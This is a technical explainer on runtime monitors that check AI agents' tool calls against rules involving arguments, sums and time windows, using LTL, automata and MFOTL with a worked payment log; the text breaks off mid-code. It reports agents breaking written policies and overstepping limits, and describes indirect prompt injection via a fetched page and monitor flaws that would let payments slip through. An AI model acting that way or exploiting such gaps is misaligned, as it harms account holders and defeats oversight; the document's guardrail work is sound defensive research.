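# Monitoring agent tool calls whose safety depends on arguments, counts and timing

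## Tool calls, traces and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other software through tools. A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email or moves money. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named function with given arguments. For example, pay(A, 400) requests a payment of $400 from account A. A wrong call can cost money or leak data, so developers add guardrails, which are components that check an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them.

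The simplest guardrails check one call at a time, which is enough to enforce a ban on deleting the customer database but not a spending limit. Whether pay(A, 400) is acceptable depends on how much account A has already paid out, and when. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science concerned with checking rules against a history of events. It took its name from a 2001 workshop, and some of its early work, at NASA's Ames Research Center, was on software for spacecraft and rovers. Its methods apply fairly directly to agents, because an agent's tool calls already form a sequence of events with names and values.

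### How an agent acts

The model requests function calls, and the developer's application executes them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from the documentation for its Claude models, describes this exchange as a loop. The application sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool accepts. The model answers with a tool's name and a set of arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same flow in five steps and advises developers to assume that one reply may contain several calls. Two requests for pay(A, 300) can therefore arrive together, and a check that enforces a limit has to count one before evaluating the other.

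The application can block a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The exception is a tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search, web fetching and code execution. The application normally receives such a call only after it has finished.

By default, tool calls get little checking, either when the model generates them or when the tools run them. OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments match a declared format, so that an amount arrives as a number and no required field is missing, but the format describes a single call and ignores earlier ones. The tools may check no more than that. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied simulated airline customer service in which the tools execute any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures observed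 with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

### Traces, monitors and safety rules

A trace is the time-stamped sequence of tool calls and results in a run. For example, "Mon 09:00 pay(A, 400), Mon 09:05 pay(B, 700)" is a trace with two events. Researchers differ over what else a trace should include. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the messages between user and agent but leaves out the model's internal reasoning. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the state of the tools at each step, such as which customer owns an order, because a call may not include these facts.

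A rule can only refer to what the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval" on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type and raised alarms on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

A monitor is a program outside the model that reads the trace and decides whether a rule holds. For example, a script that adds up each account's payments and raises an alarm when a total exceeds $1,000 is a monitor. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and "?". Later events cannot change a verdict of true or false. For a spending limit, the monitor nearly always returns "?", because an account within its limit today can exceed it tomorrow.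 When a monitor checks an agent's tool calls before they run, "?" means in practice that the call may proceed.

An online monitor reads events while the system runs, so it can refuse a payment while the agent waits. An offline monitor reads a finished recording, such as a log of last week's payments, so it can detect an unsafe call but not prevent it. According to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), offline monitoring adds little overhead to the running system beyond logging events, while online monitoring unavoidably slows it down.

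In the technical sense, a safety rule is one whose violation always shows in a finite prefix of the trace, meaning the events up to some moment. "No account may pay out more than $1,000 in any 24 hours" is a safety rule because once the excess payment has gone through, no later event can undo the violation. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi call such a prefix a bad prefix, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) adopts their term.

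By contrast, no finite trace can prove a violation of the rule "a message to the customer eventually follows each refund", because the message could still come. The monitor's verdict therefore stays at "?" however long the customer has waited. If the message must arrive within 10 minutes, the rule becomes a safety rule, and the monitor can report a violation as soon as the time runs out without a message. It needs a clock to do this because the violation is the absence of an event.

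### Finite automata and linear temporal logic

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events arrive. For example, a two-state automaton can check that some approval comes before any refund. It starts in the state "no approval yet", moves to "approved" when an approval arrives, and flags a violation if a refund arrives while it is still in the starting state. The machine stores only its current state, so it runs fast and uses very few computing resources.

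Temporal logic offers a way to write the rule down without drawing the machine. It is a formal language with operators such as "always", "once before" and "until". Its best-known version is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977 and which *AgentLTL* (2026) calls the standard temporal formalism. LTL treats a trace as a single line of steps and is propositional: every step carries facts that are true or false, with no variables for values. The refund example reads

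G(refund → P approve)

where G means "at every step from here on", the arrow means "if … then" and P means "now or at some earlier step". Other operators include F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Bollig shows how to construct, from any LTL formula, an automaton that returns the three verdicts, so an author can write the formula and leave the states to a program.

Rules of this type have caught mistakes by agents. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies a small language in the same tradition to a demonstration from Google in which one agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two others. One rule requires that a transfer to the greeting agent be followed by a call to say_hello and then a transfer back. All the rules held in ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. When a much smaller model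 ran the greeting and farewell agents, some runs broke the expected order. *AgentLTL* gives an example of two runs that end in the same answer, although the agent searched and read files first in one and retrieved nothing in the other, so a check of the final output could not distinguish them.

### Five rules

Businesses want to control more than the order of tool calls. The table lists five rules that a company might impose on an agent with access to payments, refunds and email, and shows what each rule depends on.

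| Rule | What it requires | Arguments | Counts or sums | Timing | Where a value came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rule | No account may pay out more than $1,000 in any 24 hours | account, amount | sum for each account | 24 hours | – |
| Email rate rule | The agent may send no more than five emails in any 60 seconds | – | number of emails | 60 seconds | – |
| Address rule | No email may go to an address learned from an untrusted page | address | – | – | the address |
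| Approval rule | A refund above $100 needs an approval of the same order in the previous 30 minutes | order, amount | – | 30 minutes | – |
| Confirmation rule | A message to the customer must follow each refund within 10 minutes | customer | – | 10 minutes | – |

These are ordinary rules. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an example policy very close to the spending rule. It denies a transfer when the team's spending over the past 24 hours plus the new amount would exceed the team's budget. The address rule concerns provenance, the record of which earlier inputs a value or action may depend on. The confirmation rule is slightly harder to check than it looks because a call such as refund(order 8, 150) does not contain the customer's name, so either the trace has to include it or the monitor has to look it up.

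Plain LTL cannot express most of what the table lists, because it has no variable for the account and no way to add. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that true-or-false temporal logic cannot express even a bounded error rate over a rolling window unless someone finds a finite encoding for it.

### An example log

Suppose an agent's run produces the following nine events over two days. Event 8 records a human supervisor's approval. The others are requests by the agent, and the last column gives the verdict a correct online monitor should reach before each call runs.

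| Event | Time | Call or record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:00 | pay(A, 400) | allow |
| 2 | Mon 09:05 | pay(B, 700) | allow |
| 3 | Mon 15:00 | pay(A, 500) | allow |
| 4 | Mon 15:10 | fetch_page(vendor.example), whose untrusted text contains x@example.net | allow |
| 5 | Tue 08:30 | pay(A, 200) | block |
| 6 | Tue 09:30 | pay(A, 400) | allow |
| 7 | Tue 09:31 | send_email(x@example.net) | block |
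| 8 | Tue 09:40 | approve(order 7) | allow |
| 9 | Tue 09:45 | refund(order 8, 150) | block |

By Monday afternoon account A has paid out $900 and account B $700. The monitor has to keep a separate total for each account. With a single running total, it would have refused event 2, because $400 and $700 make $1,100, even though neither account was near its limit.

Event 5 is the smallest payment in the log and the only one that should be blocked. At 08:30 on Tuesday, the 24-hour window starts at 08:30 on Monday, so it includes both earlier payments from A, and another $200 would bring the account's total for the window to $1,100. A counter that resets at midnight would not have blocked the payment.

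An hour later the agent requests $400 from the same account, twice as much as before, and the monitor should allow it. The window now begins at 09:30 on Monday, so it excludes event 1, at 09:00. Event 5 does not count because the monitor blocked it and no money moved. That leaves $500 from event 3 plus the new $400, or $900. A monitor that counted requests rather than completed payments would total $1,100 and block the payment. Blocking a call that the rule's author meant to allow is called a false block. This one would result from the monitor's bookkeeping error, even though its rule was correct.

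Event 7 looks normal on its own because the address is well-formed and the agent has sent no other email. The reason to block it is in the text of the page that the agent fetched in event 4, more than 18 hours earlier. Attackers use this route in indirect prompt injections, where they plant instructions in content that an agent will later read. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, reports that, on average across the models it covers, 19.6% of undefended attack runs ended in a compromise as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as judged by a stricter automatic check.

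Event 9 is a request for a refund above $100, made five minutes after an approval. The monitor should block the request because the approval was for order 7 and the refund is for order 8. Both the two-state automaton and the formula G(refund → P approve) would allow it, because they check only whether some approval has occurred.

The log breaks neither of the remaining rules. The agent tried to send only one email, which is below the limit of five. The refund never went through, so the agent did not have to message a customer by 09:55.

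### Why a written instruction is not enough

A simpler approach is to put the five rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. This helps but doesn't guarantee compliance. Kamath and colleagues tested agents on retail tasks where the developer's standing instructions required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund there. Overall conformance to the written policies without enforcement was 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5.

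Those are 2025 models, and stronger ones have replaced them, but newer evidence still shows violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs on average, and in 8.5% when the software also pressed them to keep going until the task was done. When the same rule was in an internal company document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs without that pressure and 43.6% with it. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output, so very few happened because the model hadn't seen the rule. Because every task put the goal in conflict with the rule, these rates should not be expected in ordinary work. The difference between models is probably the more useful finding. Under the same pressure,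 GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

The instruction can also disappear during a long run. Software that hosts agents often replaces an old conversation with a summary to save space, and the summary may keep the task but drop the prohibition. In *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents overstepped the relevant limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% does not measure how often ordinary summaries omit them.

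*VIGIL* (2026) points out that a developer cannot trust the agent, or the text that steers it, to follow a specification faithfully, but the program that hosts the agent can observe every call. That access matters for the spending rule even if the model is perfectly obedient. Monday's payments from account A may belong to a different conversation, and a model that has no record of them cannot tell that $200 more is too much.

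## Deciding whether a finite automaton is enough

A monitor that sees every payment still has to keep some record of them, and a finite automaton stores only its current state. Whether that is enough depends on how much information about past calls the monitor needs to judge the next one, and whether that amount has a bound that holds for runs of any length. If the bound is small, an automaton is enough. If it is large, an automaton can check the rule in principle but is usually the wrong way to write it. If there is no bound, no finite automaton can check the rule.

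The table applies this test to two simple rules and to the five rules from the previous section.

| Rule | What the monitor must remember | Is there a fixed bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate before reading data | whether the agent has authenticated | yes, two possibilities |
| At most five calls to one tool | the number of calls so far | yes, six possibilities |
| Email rate rule | the times of the last five emails | yes, if the clock has a fixed resolution |
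| Spending rule | each account's payments in the past 24 hours | not if new accounts can appear |
| Approval rule | the orders approved in the past 30 minutes, with times | not if new orders can appear |
| Confirmation rule | the customers still owed a message, with deadlines | not if new customers can appear |
| Address rule | every address seen on an untrusted page | no |

You can often tell from a rule's wording whether a finite automaton is enough. "The same order", "that customer" and "no account" each refer to a value that the monitor has to store, and often nobody can list the possible values in advance.

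A finite automaton is enough exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation gets the same verdict after one as after the other. Suppose a company caps account A's lifetime payments at $1,000. One payment of $900 is equivalent to payments of $400 and $500, because only the total affects later verdicts. A history with $800 in payments is not equivalent to these, since a further $150 would be acceptable after it but not after the others. An automaton needs a different state for each group, so the number of groups is the size of the smallest automaton. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) expresses the same idea through quotients, where a quotient is the set of continuations still allowed after a given history. A rule is "finite state" when it has finitely many quotients.

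### Rules that an automaton handles well

The rule "authenticate before reading data" needs two states, one for before the agent authenticates and one for after. A cap of five calls to one tool needs six allowed states, one for each number of calls so far from zero to five. A sixth call has no allowed state to go to, so the monitor blocks it.

Automata like these need no more computation on the millionth call than on the first. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) notes that every LTL formula has a monitor whose efficiency does not decline as the trace gets longer. So if plain LTL can express a rule faithfully, memory is not a reason to choose a stronger formalism.

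A time limit alone doesn't rule out a finite automaton either. When a trace advances in equal steps, "within five steps" is shorthand for a chain of "next" operators. Hornung (2015), in *Monitoring First-order Parametric Linear-time Temporal Logic*, points out that such constant bounds don't extend what LTL can express. Control engineers have long used rules like this for programs that can miss occasional deadlines but not several close together. The software package WeaklyHard builds the smallest automaton for such a rule. For "at least one deadline met in any three consecutive jobs", the automaton has three states, which record whether the program last met a deadline in the latest job, one job earlier or two jobs earlier.

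### What goes wrong without the argument

A finite automaton reads symbols from a finite list, so a propositional version of the approval rule reduces approve(order 7) to "approve" and refund(order 8, 150) to "refund". The resulting formula, G(refund → P approve), only requires an earlier approval of any order, so a monitor that checks it correctly still lets event 9 of the example log through.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail for agents that follow company procedures, describes the same fault in a travel-booking agent. The agent must check the distance of a trip before booking it. If the rule ignores the cities, checking Toronto–Chicago also permits booking Toronto–Montreal. Ignoring the cities can also cause false blocks. The company bans flights on trips shorter than 500 km, so one short trip would rule out flying on every route afterwards.

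Hornung gives an example similar to the confirmation rule, in which a formula requires a response within some number of steps after every request. If a trace contains two requests followed by one response, that response satisfies the formula for both requests. A propositional confirmation rule would likewise accept two refunds to different customers followed by one message, leaving one customer without notice. Distributed databases have the same problem, since a node should commit a transaction only after voting for that transaction, and a vote for a different one does not count. Ferreira, Policarpo and colleagues choose a logic with variables for this reason in *First-Order Linear Temporal Logic for Testing Distributed Protocols*.

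### How fast the states multiply

The obvious fix is to give each value its own symbol, such as "approve order 7" and "approve order 8". The symbols then carry enough information, but the automaton's state has to record which ones have occurred.

For the address rule, the number of states an automaton needs doubles with each additional address. Suppose an agent could have read either of two different sets of addresses on untrusted pages. At least one address is in only one of the sets. If the agent's next call is an email to that address, the monitor must block it if the agent read the set containing the address and allow it if the agent read the other set. An automaton that was in the same state in both cases would give the same verdict, and one verdict would be wrong, so each set needs its own state. There are 2^n sets of n addresses, so 20 addresses need 1,048,576 states, and an unlimited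 supply needs infinitely many. Mail systems limit the length of an address, which makes the supply finite, but the automaton would still be too large to build.

Sums need only slightly fewer states. With payments in whole dollars, a lifetime cap of $1,000 needs 1,001 allowed states for one account, one for each total from $0 to $1,000. Three accounts need 1,001^3 allowed states, or about a billion, because their totals can occur in any combination. The spending rule needs even more because its total falls as payments pass out of the 24-hour window, so the monitor has to record when each payment happened and how large it was.

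The email rate rule has no names or amounts in it, but it still produces a very large automaton. Suppose the clock ticks once a second and the agent can send at most one email per tick. To check the next email, the monitor must record which of the previous 59 seconds contained one, and at most five of them can. This takes 5,495,792 states, which is the sum of C(59, i) for i from 0 to 5, where C(59, i) is the number of ways to choose i seconds out of 59.

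A few of these states are redundant. An email sent 59 seconds ago makes no difference if the agent has sent no others, because it will leave the window long before five more can go out. *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) describes how merging equivalent states yields the smallest automaton. Here, merging leaves C(60, 5), or 5,461,512 states, less than 1% fewer than before. The same formula gives 44,850 states for "at most two missed deadlines in any 300 jobs", which agrees with the figure of about 45,000 that de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026) report in *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*. They call the size of these machines a notorious obstacle to verifying control systems. With a finer clock, at one-millisecond resolution, the email rule needs a 22-digit number of states.

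Enforcing this rule takes little memory, even though its automaton is very large. A computer can record which of 5.5 million states it is in with 23 bits, and a short program that stores the times of the last five emails can enforce the rule. But a tool that requires an explicit automaton has to construct all the states and the transitions between them. Knowing that an automaton exists is therefore little help in choosing a notation. *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019) makes the same point: "expressivity via an elaborate encoding is hardly of practical use".

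The address rule has no such short program with a fixed amount of memory, because the list of addresses has to be able to grow, whatever the notation.

### Running one copy per value

Tracking twenty known addresses doesn't require building one automaton with a state for every combination. The monitor can run twenty copies of a two-state automaton, one per address, with the states "clean" and "tainted". When the agent tries to send an email, the monitor looks up the recipient's copy. Together the copies store 20 bits, so the monitor never has to list all 1,048,576 combinations in a table.

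This design works well when the values are few and known in advance. A company with three bank accounts can run three copies of the lifetime cap, with 1,001 states each. The number of copies grows quickly when a rule relates several values to one another. Bauer and colleagues use this kind of expansion in a proof, replacing each quantifier, a phrase such as "for every order", with a clause for each possible value. In the worst case, the resulting formula grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers. With 1,000 orders and 1,000 customers, a rule about every order becomes 1,000 clauses, and a rule about every pair of an order and a customer becomes a million.

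The design fails when values first appear during the run. In the example log, nobody could have prepared a copy for x@example.net, because the address first appears in the page that the agent fetches in event 4. An attacker who plants an address can choose one that the company has never seen. Ordinary values such as order numbers also first appear during the run.

The monitor could instead create a copy whenever a new value arrives. Bauer and colleagues do this with "spawning automata", which start smaller automata for the values in each event, and Anand and colleagues likewise track each pair of cities separately. This is probably the right approach for many agents. But the collection of copies can grow with the trace, so the monitor as a whole is no longer a finite automaton. Its author also has to decide when a copy can be deleted.

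A better algorithm cannot always prevent that growth. Bauer and colleagues ran their monitor on randomly generated traces of 100 events. The monitor's size stayed roughly constant for one formula. It tended to grow for another, which required storing earlier values until a later event matched them. An older monitor that worked by rewriting the formula also tended to grow on this second formula. They argue that any method would have this problem with formulas of the second kind. They did not settle whether a program can determine, for an arbitrary formula, whether growth is unavoidable, which is one reason to do the test by hand.

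### Letting ordinary code compute the facts

It is also possible to keep the automaton and move the difficulty out of it. Before each payment, ordinary code computes a fact called within_limit, which is true if the payment keeps the account at or below $1,000 for the past 24 hours. The spending rule then becomes

G(pay → within_limit)

The automaton for this formula has a single allowed state.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a guardrail built on this pattern. ContrAgent keeps its counters outside the automaton, which receives only the results of comparisons such as "at most five calls so far". Similarly, MENTOR's check for business-class flights uses a yes-or-no fact that is true if the agent has established both that there is an urgent reason for the trip and that no economy seat is available on that route.

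This pattern is fine, but it does not show that a finite automaton is enough for the spending rule. The code behind within_limit still has to store the recent payments of every account, and that store has no fixed bound if accounts can be added. The code also does the arithmetic, which can be wrong. Resetting the totals at midnight would make within_limit wrong at event 5 of the example log, and counting requests instead of completed payments would make it wrong at event 6. The automaton would still work correctly in both cases, so a proof that it matches the formula would not find either mistake. Anyone who reviews such a guardrail should therefore spend most of their time on the code that computes the facts.

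Some of these facts are also less reliable than a computed sum. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their counters depend on the agent's software to report events faithfully. In MENTOR, a language model converts free-text tool outputs into labels such as "500 km or more". Small proprietary models did this satisfactorily in the researchers' tests, but open-weight models did it poorly without fine-tuning. A wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict even if every later step is deterministic.

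Moving arithmetic into code also hides it from tools that analyse the rules. A program that checks rules for contradictions would treat "at most five calls" and "more than seven calls" as unrelated facts, and would allow both to be true at once. Xiao and colleagues have to add the relation between such comparisons back as an extra condition. Even that is difficult with within_limit, because the analyser can't get the amounts or the window from the name.

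### Timed automata and register automata

A timed automaton extends a finite automaton with a fixed set of clocks that all advance at the same rate. A move between states can reset a clock to zero or require its reading to meet a condition such as "at most 30 minutes". For a single order, the approval rule needs one clock. The approval resets it, and the monitor allows a refund only while the clock reads 30 minutes or less.

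Clocks work particularly well for the email rate rule, which needs only five, one for each of the last five emails. The monitor allows another email only if the clock it reset longest ago reads at least 60 seconds. When it allows one, it resets that clock. The machine needs five states for the start of the run, when the agent has sent zero to four emails, and five more to track which clock is next. These ten states and five clocks replace 5.5 million states, and times no longer have to be rounded to whole seconds.

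But a basic timed automaton cannot store an order number or an amount. At event 9, its clock correctly shows that an approval occurred five minutes earlier, so it allows the refund for the wrong order. A separate clock for each order would fix this, but only for orders that the author could list beforehand. The automaton also cannot add up arbitrary amounts, so it cannot check the spending rule.

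A register automaton can instead copy a value from an event into a register and later test whether another value equals it. It would store "order 7" at event 8, then compare it with "order 8" at event 9 and block the refund because they differ.

However, the number of registers is fixed. With one register, an approval of order 9 would overwrite order 7, and the monitor would then refuse a legitimate refund of order 7. For the address rule, ten registers are too few when a page has eleven addresses. At least one address is not stored, and the machine cannot distinguish it from an address that never appeared on any page. In theory, a register automaton that can guess which address will matter needs only one register, but a monitor that runs it has to follow every possible guess at once, so it must store the whole list.

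Register automata of this kind also can't do arithmetic. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) remarks that models which treat values as bare names "typically cannot count", and it uses a more general machine whose registers hold numbers. Many authors use "register" to mean a numeric variable. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), for example, a monitor can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare the contents of its registers. One numeric register can replace the 1,001 states of the lifetime cap. Since the number in it can grow without limit, such a monitor has infinitely many possible states, and *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) cites work that uses register monitors to check safety rules that no finite automaton can check. Three accounts still need three registers, and the monitor doesn't gain another when a fourth account opens.

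*Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* combines clocks with stored values by adding variables and arithmetic to timed automata. It also lets a rule leave a name or a time limit unspecified. One example uses a four-state automaton to check whether each update to a variable reaches another variable within a given time. The monitor finds the variables and time limits for which the rule fails, so whoever writes the rule doesn't have to list the variables. To do this, it keeps sets of constraints on the unknown values, which are again stored outside the four states.

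The spending, approval, confirmation and address rules all need a table that gains a row when a new account, order, customer or address appears. Neither a fixed set of clocks nor a fixed set of registers provides this. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which has both variables and time bounds, lets an author write rules over such tables directly.

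## Writing the rule with variables, time bounds and sums

In MFOTL, the approval rule becomes

```
ALWAYS FORALL o, m.
  (refund(o, m) AND m > 100) IMPLIES ONCE[0,30min] approve(o)
```

In English, the rule is that at every point in the trace, for every order o and amount m, if the agent requests a refund of m on order o and m is above $100, then a supervisor must have approved order o no more than 30 minutes earlier. The same o appears in both refund and approve, so an approval of order 7 cannot justify a refund of order 8.

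### When a formula holds

*Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) defines the logic over a sequence of time-points. Each time-point i has a time-stamp τ(i) and a set of events. Time-stamps can repeat but never decrease. A time-point can hold several events, but in the example log each event has its own time-point.

A formula holds or fails at one time-point, for given values of its variables. At event 8 of the log, approve(o) holds if o is order 7 and fails for every other order. FORALL o requires the rest of the formula to hold for every value of o, and EXISTS o requires it to hold for at least one. The temporal operators refer to other time-points, and the interval I sets how far away these can be.

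| Formula | Holds at time-point i if |
|---|---|
| PREVIOUS[I] φ | φ holds at time-point i−1, and τ(i) − τ(i−1) is in I |
| ONCE[I] φ | φ holds at some j ≤ i with τ(i) − τ(j) in I |
| φ SINCE[I] ψ | ψ holds at some j ≤ i with τ(i) − τ(j) in I, and φ holds at every time-point after j, up to and including i |
| EVENTUALLY[I] φ | φ holds at some j ≥ i with τ(j) − τ(i) in I |
| φ UNTIL[I] ψ | ψ holds at some j ≥ i with τ(j) − τ(i) in I, and φ holds at every time-point from i up to but not including j |
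| ALWAYS φ | φ holds at every j ≥ i |

A square bracket includes the endpoint of an interval and a round one excludes it. An operator without an interval has no time limit, so ONCE, EVENTUALLY and ALWAYS without intervals are the P, F and G of the first section.

At event 9, o is order 8 and m is 150. The amount is above 100, so the formula holds only if there is an approve(order 8) between 09:15 and 09:45 on Tuesday. The only approval in that half hour is for order 7, so the formula fails and the monitor blocks the refund. If the agent had requested the same refund for order 7, the formula would have held, because that approval was five minutes old. There is no refund at the other eight events, so the IMPLIES holds automatically.

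Writing the rule out also exposes questions that the English version leaves open. Can a supervisor withdraw an approval? If so, SINCE can replace ONCE:

```
(NOT revoke(o)) SINCE[0,30min] approve(o)
```

This requires an approval in the past 30 minutes and no revocation after it. Can the agent use one approval for two refunds? The original formula allows that. To prevent it, the author can add a second condition on the refund:

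```
PREVIOUS ((NOT EXISTS n. refund(o, n)) SINCE approve(o))
```

The condition requires that no refund of the order had followed its latest approval, up to the time-point before this request. Without PREVIOUS, the condition would always fail, because SINCE includes the current time-point, which contains a refund.

The address rule needs no time limit. The application extracts the addresses from each untrusted page and records an event for each one, such as untrusted_address(x@example.net) at event 4. The rule is then

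```
ALWAYS FORALL x, id.
  send_email(x, id) IMPLIES NOT ONCE untrusted_address(x)
```

or, in English, whenever the agent requests an email to x, no untrusted page has contained x so far. Here id is an identifier that the application gives each email. The formula is a little stricter than the rule it stands for, because an address can appear on an untrusted page and also be a customer's address in the company's own records. It also misses an address that the agent assembles from fragments, which calls for a fuller record of provenance.

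Privacy rules often have the opposite form, in which an earlier event permits an action. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) expresses "no use of personal data without earlier consent" as `uses(app, data, user, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(user, app, purpose)`. ONCE has no interval here, so consent never expires.

The confirmation rule concerns the future:

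```
ALWAYS FORALL o, m, c.
  (refund(o, m) AND owner(o, c)) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,10min] message(c)
```

In English, the rule is that whenever the agent refunds an order o that belongs to customer c, it sends c a message within 10 minutes. The application looks up the order's owner and records owner(o, c) at the same time-point as the refund. If the lookup fails and the application records no owner, the left side of IMPLIES is false, so the rule holds even if the agent sends no message. A failed lookup should therefore block the refund.

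### Adding and counting

Plain MFOTL has no operator for sums. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks logs against MFOTL formulas extended with aggregation. Their main example limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. The spending rule has almost the same form:

```
ALWAYS FORALL a, s.
  (s <- SUM m; a  ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, m, id)) IMPLIES s <= 1000
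```

The part in parentheses collects the payments of the past 24 hours, groups them by account a and adds up the amounts m in each group. Like a GROUP BY query in SQL, it produces a table with one row per account. The whole rule means that at every time-point, for every account a, if s is the total that a paid out in the past 24 hours, then s is at most $1,000.

Before evaluating the formula, the monitor adds the requested call to the trace. If it blocks the call, it removes it again. The example log then gives these totals:

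| Event | A's payments in the window | Total for A | Total for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | – | allow |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 700 | allow |
| 3 | 400 + 500 | 900 | 700 | allow |
| 5 | 400 + 500 + 200 | 1,100 | 700 | block |
| 6 | 500 + 400 | 900 | – | allow |

At event 6 account B has no row, because its only payment is 24 hours and 25 minutes old.

The email rate rule counts instead of adding, and it has no groups:

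```
ALWAYS FORALL n.
  (n <- CNT id  ONCE[0,60s) send_email(x, id)) IMPLIES n <= 5
```

In English: at every time-point, the number of emails in the past 60 seconds is at most five.

### Choices that change the meaning of a limit

**Endpoints.** Suppose a scheduled job pays $600 from one account at exactly 09:00:00 every day. With the interval [0,24h), yesterday's payment has left the window and every payment goes through. With [0,24h], the two payments add up to $1,200 and the monitor blocks every second one. The two intervals are easy to confuse, and the MonPoly paper has [0,30) in the text's formula but [0,30] in the tool's input file. Both give the same result on the sample log because nobody in it makes two withdrawals exactly 30 days apart. But the sample's time-stamps are whole days, so [0,30] covers 31 dates. The 2008 definitions use whole numbers and exclude the upper endpoint, so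 "within 5 time units" becomes [0,6).

MonPoly's default time unit is one second, so an author who writes [0,30] and means minutes gets an approval that expires after 30 seconds. A spending limit that uses [0,24] to mean hours would cover only 24 seconds, and an agent could empty an account by waiting longer than that between payments.

**Sliding window or calendar day.** "$1,000 a day" could mean any 24-hour period or the time since midnight. For the second meaning, the application records the date with each payment, and the rule sums payments by account and date. Events 5 and 6 then both pass. The day's total after event 6 is $600, although A has paid out $1,100 in under 19 hours. An agent could also pay $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A calendar limit is still the right choice if the company's budget resets each day, but the rule's author then has to specify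 a time zone.

**Whether the requested call counts.** The interval [0,24h) includes zero, so the sum includes the payment that the agent is requesting. If the monitor evaluated the formula before adding the request, it would compute a total of $900 at event 5 and allow the payment, whatever its size, because $900 is within the limit.

A rule could instead add the requested amount to the sum of earlier payments and compare the result with 1,000, but this can miss a violation when the account has made no recent payments. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, defines aggregation so that a group with no events has no row, rather than a row with a total of zero. A formula that looks for violations by combining the request with the account's row therefore finds none, and the account's first payment passes at any size.

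**The clock.** In Hublet and colleagues' design, the program that enforces the rules reads the time from a reference clock. A guardrail for agents should do the same and never accept a time that the model supplies as an argument. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide which moment counts as the time of a payment. If the rule used execution times, and the bank didn't execute the first payment in the log until 09:35 on Monday, that payment would still be in the window at event 6. The total would be $1,300, and the monitor would block the call.

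Timestamps from several machines can also arrive out of order. In the retrospective, Basin and colleagues use the word "trace" only for input that lists events in the order they happened. Most of their tools assume such input.

### Two payments that count as one

MFOTL works with sets, which contain each item only once. Suppose account A makes two $600 payments an hour apart, and the formula sums over ONCE[0,24h) pay(a, m), which has no payment identifier. Both payments produce the same pair, (A, 600), so the sum is $600 and the monitor allows $1,200 to leave the account.

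MonPoly's sample log contains this case. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. The tool correctly reports $12,000 because its formula includes tp(i), a built-in predicate that gives the number of the time-point. The two withdrawals have different values of i, so the sum counts both. Without tp(i), the sum would be $6,000 and the tool would report nothing.

For agents, tp(i) is not enough, because a model can request two identical payments in one reply. If the application records both at the same time-point, the set still contains only one pay(A, 600). A transaction identifier solves both problems, which is why the spending formula above uses pay(a, m, id). The application should create the identifier, since a model could repeat one by mistake. It should also give each call its own time-point. Otherwise the monitor evaluates the two payments together and gets a total of $1,200,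 when it could have allowed the first and blocked the second.

The example log would not reveal this mistake. Account A makes two payments of $400, but they are more than 24 hours apart, so a formula without identifiers gives the right verdict at every event. A test that catches the mistake needs two equal payments in the same window.

### Which formulas a monitor can evaluate

A monitor cannot try every possible order number to see whether the approval rule holds for it. MonPoly and related tools search for violations instead. They drop ALWAYS and FORALL, negate what remains and list the values that satisfy it. For the approval rule, the search is

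```
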